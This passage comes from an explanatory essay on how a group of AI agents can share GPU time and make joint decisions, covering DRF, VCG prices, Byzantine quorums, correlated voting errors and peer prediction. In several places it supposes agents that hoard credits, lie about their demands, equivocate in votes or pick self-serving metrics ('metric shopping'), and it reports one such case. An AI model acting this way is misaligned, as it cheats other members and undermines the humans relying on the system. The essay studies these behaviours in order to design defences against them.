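If the second agent claims to need 2 GB per task, the memory sum rises to 4/3, which is still below 3/2, so *x* does not change. The agent receives 4 GB instead of 2 but still runs two tasks. If it claims 6 GB, the memory sum rises to 2 and *x* falls to 1/2. The agent gets only 4.5 CPUs, enough for one and a half tasks.

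*Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) reports an adversarial strategy in which users get more resources from DRF by inflating their demands. This need not contradict the claim that DRF is strategyproof. The 2 GB lie also gets the agent more memory without helping it finish more work.

Parkes and colleagues proved that DRF also withstands groups that coordinate their reports. Whatever the others claim, an honest member does at least as well as it would with an equal split of everything and does not prefer another member's allocation. The first guarantee holds because no *dᵢᵣ* can exceed 1, so with *n* members *x* cannot fall below 1/*n*.

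DRF is also Pareto efficient for the needs that members report, meaning that no other allocation would help one member without hurting another. The 6 GB lie cuts the first agent from 3 tasks to 2.25 but also hurts the liar, so a self-interested agent would not tell it. A spiteful one might, and the guaranteed minimum then limits the damage. The designer can also give members different weights, so that A's three agents count as one owner.

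A scheduler that tries only to keep the machines full has no such protection. Ghodsi and colleagues describe two users who share 100 CPUs and 100 GB, and whose tasks each need 1 CPU and 2 GB. If one user claims to need 2 CPUs and 2 GB per task, the scheduler favours that user because those tasks appear to fill the machines.

DRF can reduce total welfare, which Parkes and colleagues measured by adding up the members' usable dominant shares. With *m* types of resource, DRF may achieve only about 1/*m* of the highest possible total. No other rule can guarantee more if it is strategyproof, envy-free, or at least as good for everyone as an equal split.

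Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, use a less demanding benchmark, the best total possible without envy and with everyone at least as well off as under an equal split. For two resources and *n* members, they designed a strategyproof rule for which the benchmark is at most 1 + 1/*n* times the rule's own total, or about 11% higher with nine members. With *m* resources, where *m* is three or more, no strategyproof rule that leaves everyone at least as well off as under an equal split can guarantee better than a factor of *m*, even if it uses randomness. If the nine agents shared processors, memory and bandwidth, the benchmark could therefore be three times what they got in the worst case. In tests on demands based on Google's records, the two-resource rule stayed close to the benchmark.

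All these results assume that half the resources for a task complete half the task. Parkes and colleagues proved that when a job needs its whole bundle before it can start, no strategyproof rule can be Pareto efficient and also guarantee each agent at least as good an outcome as an equal split. Their mechanism for such jobs gives up strategyproofness. To keep the equal-split guarantee, a designer whose agents run large, indivisible jobs must accept either that some machines may sit idle or that agents can sometimes gain by lying.

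### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves prices

Prices let the designer compare what the hours are worth to different members. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction from one item to any set of possible allocations. Its name comes from papers by William Vickrey (1961), Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973).

Each member *j* reports *vⱼ(x)*, the value it places on every possible allocation *x*. The centre chooses *x\**, the allocation with the highest total reported value, and charges member *i*

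*pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x\*)*.

The first term is the most the other members could have had if *i* had not taken part. The second is what they have under the chosen allocation. The payment is therefore the loss *i* causes the others.

Suppose three agents each want one of two equal blocks of GPU time. As before, a block is worth 9 credits to D's agent, 7 to B's and 4 to E's, so the blocks go to D's and B's agents. D's agent pays 4 credits, because the others would get 7 + 4 = 11 credits of value without it and get 7 with it. B's agent also pays 4, because the others would get 9 + 4 = 13 without it and get 9 with it. E's agent pays nothing, because the others get 16 with or without it.

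The winners can pay different prices. If one of A's agents also wants both blocks together and values the pair at 15, the blocks still go to D's and B's agents, whose values add up to 16. But if either winner had been absent, both blocks would have gone to A's agent. D's agent therefore pays 15 − 7 = 8, and B's agent pays 15 − 9 = 6.

Honesty is best because of how the payoff is built. Member *i*'s value minus its payment is

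*vᵢ(x\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x\*) − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x)*.

The last term doesn't depend on *i*'s report. The first two add up to *i*'s true value plus the others' reported values. If *i* tells the truth, the centre chooses the allocation that maximises this sum, so a lie can't lead to a better one. This protects the mechanism against bidders who lie on their own, but bidders who cooperate can still defeat it.

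A member gains nothing by lying on its own, and the blocks go where they are worth most, but the payments create waste. In the example with three agents, the designer collects 8 credits and cannot simply share them out. If it returned a third to each agent, E's agent could bid 6.90 instead of 4. It would still lose, but the price would rise to 6.90, and its refund would rise from about 2.67 to 4.60. The designer has to keep the money, destroy it, or return it so that no member's bid affects its own refund.

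If the agents pay with their owners' real money, the richest owner can also buy most of the hours every day, even when VCG works as intended.

In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, Grassi (2026) applies the general form of these payments to teams of AI agents with a common objective. Each agent receives a transfer of *−L + hᵢ*, where *L* measures how far the system falls short of its goal and *hᵢ* is an amount the agent cannot affect. Given what the others do, the action that maximizes an agent's transfer minus its private costs is also the best action for the whole team. The planner does not need to know those costs, but it does need an exact formula for *L*, and the main guarantees require *L* to be smooth and convex. Such a formula would be hard to write for the quality of a code repository. The scheme also does not ensure that payments balance receipts.

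### Trades between members and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Another way to fix the waste from quotas is to let owners trade them. Suppose D's agent holds a block that is worth 3 credits to it and 8 to B's agent. Under VCG payments, B's agent pays 3, the value D's agent gives up. D's agent receives 8, the value B's agent gains from the block, so the designer has to supply the other 5.

The shortfall arises because each side must keep the full 5-credit gain from the trade, or it could do better by misreporting. The two sides must therefore receive 10 credits in total, but the trade creates only 5.

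The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which the piano example illustrated, implies that no other mechanism avoids the problem. The theorem applies when one buyer and one seller each know only their own value, the ranges of their possible values overlap, and every value in each range is possible. No mechanism can then simultaneously make every worthwhile trade, make honesty an equilibrium, leave neither side worse off on average for joining, and run without outside money.

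A designer might therefore give up some trades. A fixed price of 5 credits keeps both sides honest and needs no subsidy, but it prevents a trade between a seller who values the block at 6 and a buyer who values it at 8. The designer could instead pay the subsidy, or require owners to accept the mechanism's results even when those results leave them worse off. Dropping the requirement that members report honestly would not help, because of the revelation principle.

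Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that full efficiency is possible if the parties begin with equal shares of the asset instead of one owning all of it. This is a reason to start the pool with equal entitlements. The efficiency loss also shrinks as more buyers and sellers join a market, but for goods that everyone shares, such as a common set of software tests, the problem gets worse as the group grows.

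### Credits that cannot be cashed

Artificial currencies keep prices but stop owners from using money to get more GPU time. The designer might give each owner 100 credits a week to spend on GPU time and forbid owners to exchange them for money. How well this works depends on what else the credits can buy.

The simplest version gives everyone an equal budget for one period and lets them trade resources in a competitive market. In the example with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, two honest agents would run about 4.09 and 1.64 tasks and use all the CPUs and memory. But Ghodsi and colleagues show that the method is not strategyproof. If the second agent claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, it runs 1.8 tasks, and the first agent drops to 3.6.

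Network engineers call this division of resources proportional fairness. *Multi-resource fairness* (2014) gives the example of a user who needs half of a second resource. Claiming to need two-thirds raises the user's allocation from 2/3 to 3/4, but claiming to need all of that resource lowers it to 1/2. A user has to know the others' needs to judge how much to exaggerate. Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, argue that strategyproofness is therefore unimportant when jobs come and go at random, and that proportional fairness performs better than DRF. Their argument is plausible for a large public cluster but less convincing for nine agents that meet every day, because they can learn each other's needs.

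If members can save credits, spending one means giving up the time it could buy later. If that time is worth *λ* to a member, winning a block worth *v* at a price of *p* yields a net gain of *v − λp*, so the member's best bid in a second-price auction is *v/λ*. If *λ* is the same for every member, the one that values the block most still bids highest. The main failures of artificial currencies occur when *λ* differs between members or changes suddenly.

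Hoarding is one of them. If A saves its credits for four weeks while the other owners spend theirs, it enters the fifth week with 500 credits, and the other four have 400 between them. A can then win almost any block it wants. Saving for a deadline is a legitimate use of credits, but a misaligned agent could save for the week in which taking the hours would do the most harm. The designer can cap balances to limit this.

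Expiry dates also discourage hoarding, but they distort bids at the end of the period. An agent with 40 credits left on the last day loses nothing by bidding all 40 for a block worth 1 to it, because *λ* has fallen to zero. The same happens when an owner is about to leave the project. If balances instead shrink by a few per cent a day, there is no final day on which everyone spends at once.

A sixth owner that joins with no savings will lose to established owners whenever hours are scarce. But if new owners receive a generous starting grant, existing owners gain by registering new members of their own. The designer could fund smaller grants by taxing large balances.

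Being able to issue credits does not remove the Myerson-Satterthwaite problem. The designer can create credits to cover the shortfall on a trade, but then everyone else's credits buy less. Owners can also undo the arrangement by secretly selling credits to each other for cash.

### Contributing too little

Shared systems can also fail because members contribute too little. Suppose an hour spent writing tests costs an owner 3 credits and saves each of the five owners 2. The hour is worth 10 credits in total, but the owner doing the work pays 3 and gets back only 2. Each owner therefore waits for another to do it, which economists call free-riding.

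Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that no way of sharing a team's output can fully solve this problem if members see only the joint result and the shares always add up to it. Let *y* be the output and *sᵢ(y)* member *i*'s share. A member will work as hard as the team needs only if it keeps all of each extra unit it produces, so *sᵢ* must rise by 1 whenever *y* rises by 1. With *n* members, the shares would have to rise by *n* in total, but there is only one extra unit to divide.

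Under Holmström's remedy, the shares total less than the output when the team falls short. If all five owners contribute an hour of testing, the result is worth 50 credits and each receives 10. If the result is worth less, nobody receives anything. An owner that skips its hour saves 3 credits but loses 10. However, an owner that expects another to shirk has no reason to work, so nobody contributing is also an equilibrium. One faulty agent can make everyone lose the reward, and whoever keeps the forfeited credits profits when the team fails.

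Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, avoid Holmström's limit by scoring each contribution separately. In their mechanism, language models work on a task one after another. Each sees either the previous agent's output or all the earlier outputs, and the last agent's output is the final answer. Agent *i*'s reward in training is

*Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P·1[C < B] + γ(cᵢ/B)C*.

Here *ℓᵢ* is the cost of the agent's effort, *C* is the score of the final answer, and *cᵢ* is the score of the agent's own contribution. The second term is the agent's equal share of the group's return, and *ρ* sets the size of that return. The third term subtracts a penalty *P* if the final score is below a threshold *B*. The last term adds a bonus, scaled by *γ*, that grows with both the agent's own score and the group's.

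The paper proves that if *ρ*, *γ* and *P* are large enough, the sequential game has exactly one equilibrium, in which every agent contributes. But the condition on *ρ* already requires each agent's share of the group return to exceed the marginal cost of effort, which removes much of the usual temptation to free-ride. The testing example, where the share was 2 and the cost was 3, does not meet this condition. The rewards also do not have to add up to a fixed total, because the trainer can award any number of points.

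Liang and colleagues tested two teams of three small models, with and without the mechanism, on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). One team combined LLaMA 3.1-8B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and the other used three copies of Qwen3-8B. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Team | Outputs each agent sees | MMLU without | MMLU with | GSM8K without | GSM8K with |
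|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Previous one | 72 | 78 | 79 | 93 |
| Three Qwen | Previous one | 71 | 78 | 77 | 94 |
| Mixed | All earlier ones | 71 | 72 | 77 | 96 |
| Three Qwen | All earlier ones | 68 | 80 | 74 | 95 |

The mechanism raised GSM8K scores by 14 to 21 points. But a single Qwen3-8B with a few worked examples in its prompt scored 92%, so the teams without the mechanism did much worse than one of their own members working alone, and most of the gain made up for that loss. In some cases, the order of the agents mattered more than the mechanism. When each agent saw only the previous output, the mixed team's GSM8K score ranged from 66% to 95% depending on the order, and was lowest when the smallest model came last. The comparison also tests the mechanism only as a whole, so it does not separate the effect of the reward formula from that of the extra training.

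An owner that trains its own team could use this method. The designer of the GPU pool would instead have to reward agents for tests with credits or hours, and would need a reliable way to score each test, because agents that earn credits for testing have a reason to write many low-value tests.

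## Make group decisions without one trusted member

The rules for dividing hours still need someone to apply them, and the nine agents must also decide together what to merge. If a single agent counts the votes, it can announce any result it likes. Spreading the work over several members prevents this only if enough of them are honest and they don't all make the same mistakes.

### How many faulty members a group can withstand

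Without a trusted vote counter, each agent keeps its own record of the group's decisions and compares it with the others' by exchanging messages. A faulty agent can send conflicting messages to different agents. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem using generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

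Three generals cannot manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose D's agent acts as commander and tells one of B's agents to merge a change, but E's agent says that D's agent told it to reject the change. B's agent can't tell whether E's agent is lying or D's agent sent two different orders. It has to follow the order it received directly, because D's agent may be honest. If E's agent is honest, it has to do the same. So if D's agent did send two different orders, B's agent merges the change and E's agent rejects it.

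The same limit applies to larger groups. If a procedure let nine agents withstand any three faulty ones, three agents could each simulate three of the nine and withstand one faulty agent among themselves, which is impossible. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* arbitrary faults. Nine agents can therefore withstand at most two faulty members, and owner A has three agents.

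Lamport and colleagues showed that unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because E's agent could no longer misquote D's. But their solution assumes that members can tell when a message is missing. On a network with unpredictable delays, a silent member may be faulty or just slow. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol for such networks that needs 3*f* + 1 members even though they sign their messages.

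The reason has to do with the quorum, the number of members who must agree before a decision takes effect. A group of *n* members cannot insist on more than *n* − *f* votes, because the *f* faulty members may never reply. Any two quorums of size *q* have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. At least one of these must be honest, since an honest member won't endorse two conflicting decisions. The quorum must therefore satisfy

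*q ≤ n − f* and *2q − n ≥ f + 1*,

which is possible only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1.

For nine agents with up to two faulty, a quorum of six is enough, because any two groups of six share at least three agents and at least one of those is honest. Owner A's three agents could break this guarantee by sending one version of a change to B's and D's agents and another to C's and E's, then voting for both. Each version would get six votes, and the agents would end up with conflicting records. A quorum of seven would prevent this, but A could then block every decision by not voting, because there are only six other agents.

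Counting by owner solves the problem with A, since five owners can withstand one faulty owner with a quorum of four. It doesn't protect against a flaw in the shared model, which affects more than one owner. The designer could also require approval from agents on four different models. Neither A's agents nor the agents on the shared model could then force a change through, although either group might be able to block one. A blocked change is usually the better risk, since a human can step in when merges stop, but a bad merge may do harm before anyone notices.

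This protection can add little delay. Castro and Liskov built a file service on their protocol that ran only 3% slower than a standard one. However, the protocol ensures only that honest members keep the same record, so whether the group makes good decisions still depends on how its members vote. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty user with permission to write to a shared file can still fill it with garbage.

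### Voters that make the same mistakes

Suppose each of the nine agents judges a proposed change correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least five are right is

*Σ C(9, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ*, summed from *k* = 5 to 9,

or about 90%. This is the appeal of majority voting. But if the five agents on the shared model always vote alike, they decide every vote, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

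A larger quorum helps less than it seems to. If errors are independent, a bad change gets six votes only about 2.5% of the time. If the five agents always vote together, a bad change they support needs only one more mistaken vote, and bad changes pass about 23% of the time. Giving each of the five models one vote would make the majority right about 84% of the time, if different models err independently.

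Copies of a model tend to make the same choices. Besides the 18 agents that chose the same name for a branch of code, Anthropic found that agents in a writing workshop repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When it asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

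In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They then estimated how correlated the voters' errors were, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the voters always err together. When they asked the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers gave almost no improvement. For openly available models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

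In their simplest model, all voters are equally accurate. If each is right with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, then the error rate of a majority vote approaches

*Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)*

as the number of voters grows, where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.6, this is about 25%. However many such voters the designer added, the majority would be right only about 75% of the time, well short of the 90% that nine independent voters achieve.

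The loss can also be expressed as an effective number of voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives this number as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the ordinary correlation between their votes. It reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from one model. At those values, nine answers are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.7 independent ones.

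A vote among different models can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often favoured the mistake.

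Agents that rely on the same evidence can also make the same errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that used retrieved documents to decide how real events had turned out. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, typically because the documents were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Nine agents on nine different models could likewise fail in the same way if they all relied on one faulty test report.

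The evidence is mixed on which models err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. After adjusting for capability and type of task, Li and Hai found that belonging to the same family had no clear effect on errors about bad cases. Choosing models from different companies is a reasonable start, but the designer should also test the agents on old changes of known quality to see which agents fail together.

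The same test can help set the voting threshold. Li and Hai chose a threshold for each committee based on its members' error rates and the relative harm of accepting something bad or rejecting something good. This reduced losses on new cases by about 16% compared with simple majority. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for relative harm and individual error rates, and the rest from allowing for correlated errors.

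Correlated errors also make unanimous approval weaker evidence that a proposal is good. Five agents that each approve a bad change 25% of the time will all approve it about 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 25% of the time if they always err together. Li and Hai show that if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote.

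### Strategic voting and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

So far the agents have voted for what they believe is right, but they may vote strategically instead. Under majority rule, strategic voting doesn't help an agent on a single yes-or-no question, because voting against the outcome it prefers can only make that outcome less likely. With three or more options, an agent can sometimes get a result it likes better by misreporting its preferences.

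Suppose the agents must choose between rewriting the scheduler, patching it and leaving it alone. Each votes for one option, and ties go to the option proposed first, which was the rewrite. Four agents vote for the rewrite and four for the patch. E's agent most wants to leave the scheduler alone, but prefers the patch to the rewrite. If it votes honestly, the rewrite wins on the tie-break. If it votes for the patch, the patch wins five votes to four.

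Asking members for full rankings doesn't prevent strategic voting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that when members may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that picks one winner from their rankings without using chance.

The theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate must exist, but not that they are common or easy to find. E's agent had to know that the other eight votes would be tied. Secret, simultaneous ballots make that harder to know, although an agent on the shared model might predict the votes of the other four agents on that model by considering what it would do in their place.

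A designer can avoid the theorem by making the choice random. If the system draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, every agent does best by naming its true favourite, and no agent controls the outcome. But an option with a single supporter would win one time in nine, and A's agents would decide a third of all votes. This may be acceptable for choosing which harmless experiment to run first, but not for deciding whether to merge code.

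### The median rule

Some choices are simpler because the options lie along a line. Suppose the agents must set a time limit for an automatic test. Each agent has an ideal limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that members may rank the options in any order.

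The agents report 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 31, 33, 35 and 40 minutes. The mean is about 29, and the median (the middle value) is 30. If the agent that wants 40 reports 400 instead, the mean rises to about 69, but the median stays at 30.

Under the mean, the agent could get exactly what it wanted by reporting 137, which would bring the average to 40. Under the median, it can't gain by lying. Its honest report is already above the middle, so a higher one changes nothing, and a report below 30 would move the median further from what it wants. Agents that want less than 30 can't gain either, by the same reasoning in reverse, and the agent that wants 30 already has its ideal, so the median rule is strategyproof.

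The median also limits the damage from arbitrary faults. If fewer than half the reports are false, the median cannot fall outside the range of the honest ones. Lamport and colleagues suggested the median as one way for loyal generals to combine values that have a natural order. But if the five agents on the shared model all give the same report, that report is the median whatever the other four report. The designer could use one report per owner or per model instead.

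The designer can also bias the result by adding fixed votes to the members' reports. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that this preserves strategyproofness. With two fixed votes at 20 minutes, the median of all eleven values is 27 minutes. A long limit then needs support from more members.

The guarantee fails if preferences are not single-peaked. An agent might have a full set of tests that takes 40 minutes and a short set that takes 20, and have no use for the time in between. If it can't get 40, it might report 20 to bring the median down to 27, closer to its second choice. Programming languages have no natural order, so the median rule doesn't apply to a choice between them.

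### Writing one text together

Agents may also have to write something together, such as a report to all five owners. There are too many possible texts to vote on. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction that generates the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each agent submits a bid, and its model gives a probability for every possible next token. The mechanism combines the probabilities, draws a token and repeats until the text is complete.

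Duetting and Zuo (2025), in *Mechanism design for large language models*, a later summary of the work, give an example in which three agents continue the phrase "Mechanism Design for". One wants "Large" with probability 0.8 and "Generative" with probability 0.2. Another wants only "Large", and the last wants only "Generative". They bid 1, 2 and 2. Weighting each agent's probabilities by its bid gives "Large" a probability of

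*(1 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.56*.

Dütting and colleagues looked for combining rules that are monotone, meaning that a higher bid never moves the result away from what the agent prefers. The weighted average meets this condition, but a similar average of logarithms does not. Monotone rules allow a version of second-price payments. For example, the system could draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick "Large" if the number is below the combined probability. Without the agent that bid 1, that probability would be 0.5. If the system draws 0.53, the agent's bid changes the word from "Generative" to "Large". Any bid above about 0.44 would have done the same, so 0.44 is a natural price. If the system draws 0.3, the word would be "Large" even without the agent's bid, so the agent pays nothing.

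The auction's main weakness is that it assumes agents are strategic only about their bids and report their probabilities honestly. But an agent can pull the weighted average toward its own preference by exaggerating, as with the mean in the vote on time limits. The agent that wants "Large" 80% of the time could claim to want it always, which would raise the combined probability from 0.56 to 0.60, closer to the 0.8 it wants.

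Dütting and colleagues consider such manipulation implausible, because an agent would have to foresee how changing the probability of one word would affect the whole text. This is a fair point about word-by-word lies, but an owner could instead instruct or train its model to favour the owner's interests everywhere, without planning individual words. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) raises the practical objection that bidding on every token requires more communication than bidding once on a finished text.

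### Training one model together

Exaggeration clearly pays when several groups train a shared model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, analysed a service that adjusts one model to suit several groups. Sun and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which is a function that scores possible responses. The provider then chooses the model that maximises

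*Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ − D*,

where *wᵢ* is the size of group *i*, *vᵢ* is the average score its reward model gives to the new model's responses, and *D* is a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Sun and colleagues proved that without payments, a group that gives at least some value to every response, but not the same value to all, can always gain by understating the value of the response it likes least. They also showed that honesty is usually not the best strategy when the least-liked response is worth nothing to the group.

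For example, suppose owners A and B want to train a shared code reviewer that starts out giving brief comments half the time and detailed comments the other half. A values brief comments at 1 and detailed ones at 0.5, and B has the opposite values. Each owner counts as a group of size one, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of distance between probability distributions. If both owners report their values honestly, training leaves the model unchanged, and each gets an average value of 0.75. If A claims to value detailed comments at 0, the trained model gives brief comments about 62% of the time. A's average value rises to 0.81, and B's falls to 0.69.

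The remedy is a version of the VCG payments used to allocate GPU time, with the penalty *D* included in the calculation. In the example, A pays about 0.03 if it is honest and 0.12 if it lies. Its value minus its payment is 0.72 if it is honest and 0.69 if it lies, so A does better by being honest.

Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In a second test, the groups valued different qualities in summaries. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences with the other group, but adding payments made honesty the best strategy in every case they tried. However, the groups were simulated and had only two simple ways of lying, and the researchers chose from a limited set of blended models instead of training a new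 one for each report.

Calculating the payments also takes a lot of computation, because the exact amounts require one extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Comparing models saved during the main run takes almost no extra computation but no longer guarantees that honesty is best. Running short extra training sessions preserves the guarantee, but the provider may have to pay a group. Neither shortcut would help with a misaligned member that cares more about the model's behaviour than about its own payments.

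### Who controls the agenda and the measure

A member that controls what the others vote on can determine the outcome without winning more votes. Suppose the agents rank the three plans for the scheduler as follows.

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's three | Rewrite | Patch | Leave alone |
| B's two and D's one | Patch | Leave alone | Rewrite |
| C's two and E's one | Leave alone | Rewrite | Patch |

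In votes between two plans at a time, the rewrite beats the patch by six votes to three, the patch beats leaving the scheduler alone by six to three, and leaving it alone beats the rewrite by six to three, so every plan loses to one of the others. If A sets the agenda, it can get the rewrite chosen by first holding a vote between the patch and leaving the scheduler alone, which the patch wins, and then a vote between the patch and the rewrite. Whoever schedules the votes can get any of the three results, even if every agent votes honestly and every decision needs a quorum of six.

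To prevent this, the designer can draw the order at random after proposals close. The designer can also require a vote between every pair of plans. If no plan beats all the others, the group falls back on a default, such as leaving the scheduler alone. The default favours anyone who wants that outcome, so the designer should choose it before the dispute arises.

Choosing how to measure success can have the same effect. Some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents arranged a performance contest between programming languages. In its private reasoning, the agent working in Rust called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping", or picking measures for the result they would give. Such a contest can be unfair even if every measurement is accurate, because the choice of measure can decide the winner. For example, A's scheduler might be the fastest,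 while B's uses the least memory and C's has the shortest code.

The agents in that contest had no rules for settling the dispute, so they had to negotiate them when each already had a language to defend. Ghoroghi draws on the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), who argued that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on rules if they are uncertain how those rules will affect them. The owners should therefore agree on measures before anyone writes a candidate scheduler. If candidates already exist, each owner could nominate a measure, and the system could combine the measures using weights that nobody can change once testing begins.

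### Changing the rules themselves

All these protections fail if a simple majority can merge changes to the code that counts the votes. The five agents on the shared model could vote to lower the quorum from six to five, then pass whatever they liked.

Ghoroghi proposes separating ordinary rules from entrenched ones that are harder to change. In his example of an office building run by AI agents, a tenant's agent can agree to extend the usual temperature range by one degree, as long as the system logs its consent. Changing the absolute limit of 28°C requires advance notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval. He also wants every amendment recorded, because these protections fail if someone can alter the software that enforces them without being noticed. The proposal is untested, but the distinction is useful for the nine agents, whose membership list, vote-counting code,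 scheduler and amendment procedure should all be entrenched.

Making rules harder to amend protects them from capture but also makes them harder to fix. If all five owners must agree, no smaller group can capture the rules, but any owner that benefits from a bad rule can keep it. With a quorum of four, it takes two owners to block a reform. A delay gives people time to notice a harmful amendment but slows urgent repairs.

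Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, shows how a high threshold and a delay can both fail. Holders of its tokens voted on changes to its code, and an emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority put a change into effect immediately if it had been proposed at least a day earlier. In April 2022, an attacker proposed a change, waited a day, and then borrowed enough assets to briefly control more than two-thirds of the votes. The attacker approved the change and used it to empty the project's funds, which cost Beanstalk about $180 million.

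The delay came before the vote, when the proposal did not appear to have enough support to pass. A delay between the vote and the change would have given other members time to respond. Counting only votes that members had held since before the proposal would have made the borrowed votes useless. The nine agents' system should have both protections, and it should never let members buy votes with GPU credits, because A could save up its credits until it had enough to win. Any emergency procedure should be able to pause or reverse changes but not introduce new ones.

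## Get honest reports that no one can check directly

Auctions and votes depend on what members report, and often nobody can check the reports. If two agents review a change to the repository and call it sound, a subtle fault might not appear for a year, and there may never be a settled answer about whether the code is easy to maintain. But the designer can compare the two reviews. Because both agents looked at the same code, an honest review from one helps predict the other's, and the designer can base each agent's reward on how well its review predicts the other.

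### Proper scoring rules

The method builds on a simpler one for reports that somebody can check later. Suppose E's agent thinks a change has a 70% chance of breaking the build, and everyone will find out tomorrow whether it does. The designer could pay the agent credits equal to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On average, an honest report of 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 credits, but a report of 1 earns 0.7, so the agent gains by exaggerating.

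A scoring rule is a formula that turns reported probabilities and the actual outcome into a reward. It is proper if members get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The quadratic rule pays

*S(q, j) = 2qⱼ − Σₖ qₖ²*,

where *qₖ* is the reported probability of outcome *k*, and *j* is the outcome that occurs. If the member's true beliefs are *pₖ*, its expected score is

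*Σₖ pₖ² − Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²*.

Only the second sum depends on the report, and it is zero when the member is honest. E's agent now expects 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.40 from reporting 1. Another strictly proper rule pays the logarithm of the probability the member gave to the actual outcome.

### Scoring one report against another

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed using another member's report in place of the outcome. This is peer scoring, which economists usually call peer prediction. Each member reports only what it observed. The mechanism uses this report to predict what another member will report, then scores the first member on how well the prediction matches the other member's actual report.

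Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents, each of type H or L. In the GPU pool, these could be B's agent and D's agent, each testing half of a change. An agent is type H if it finds no fault and type L if it finds one. Half of the changes are sound and pass both tests. The rest have one fault, which is equally likely to be in either half. The designer wants both agents to approve sound changes and reject faulty ones, but each agent would rather approve everything.

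An agent that finds a fault knows the other agent has found none. An agent that finds no fault assigns probability 2/3 to the other being type H, because half of all changes are sound and a quarter have a fault in the other agent's half. The mechanism therefore treats a report of H as the prediction (2/3, 1/3) and a report of L as the prediction (1, 0). The quadratic rule gives these scores.

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
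|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a type H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from lying. A type L agent expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Both types gain 2/9 by being honest, which is the squared distance between the two predictions, (1/3)² + (1/3)².

The mechanism requires both agents to approve if both report H, and to reject otherwise. It also subtracts whatever an agent would gain from approving. The agents then have only their scores to maximise, and every decision is correct.

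### What the designer has to know and pay

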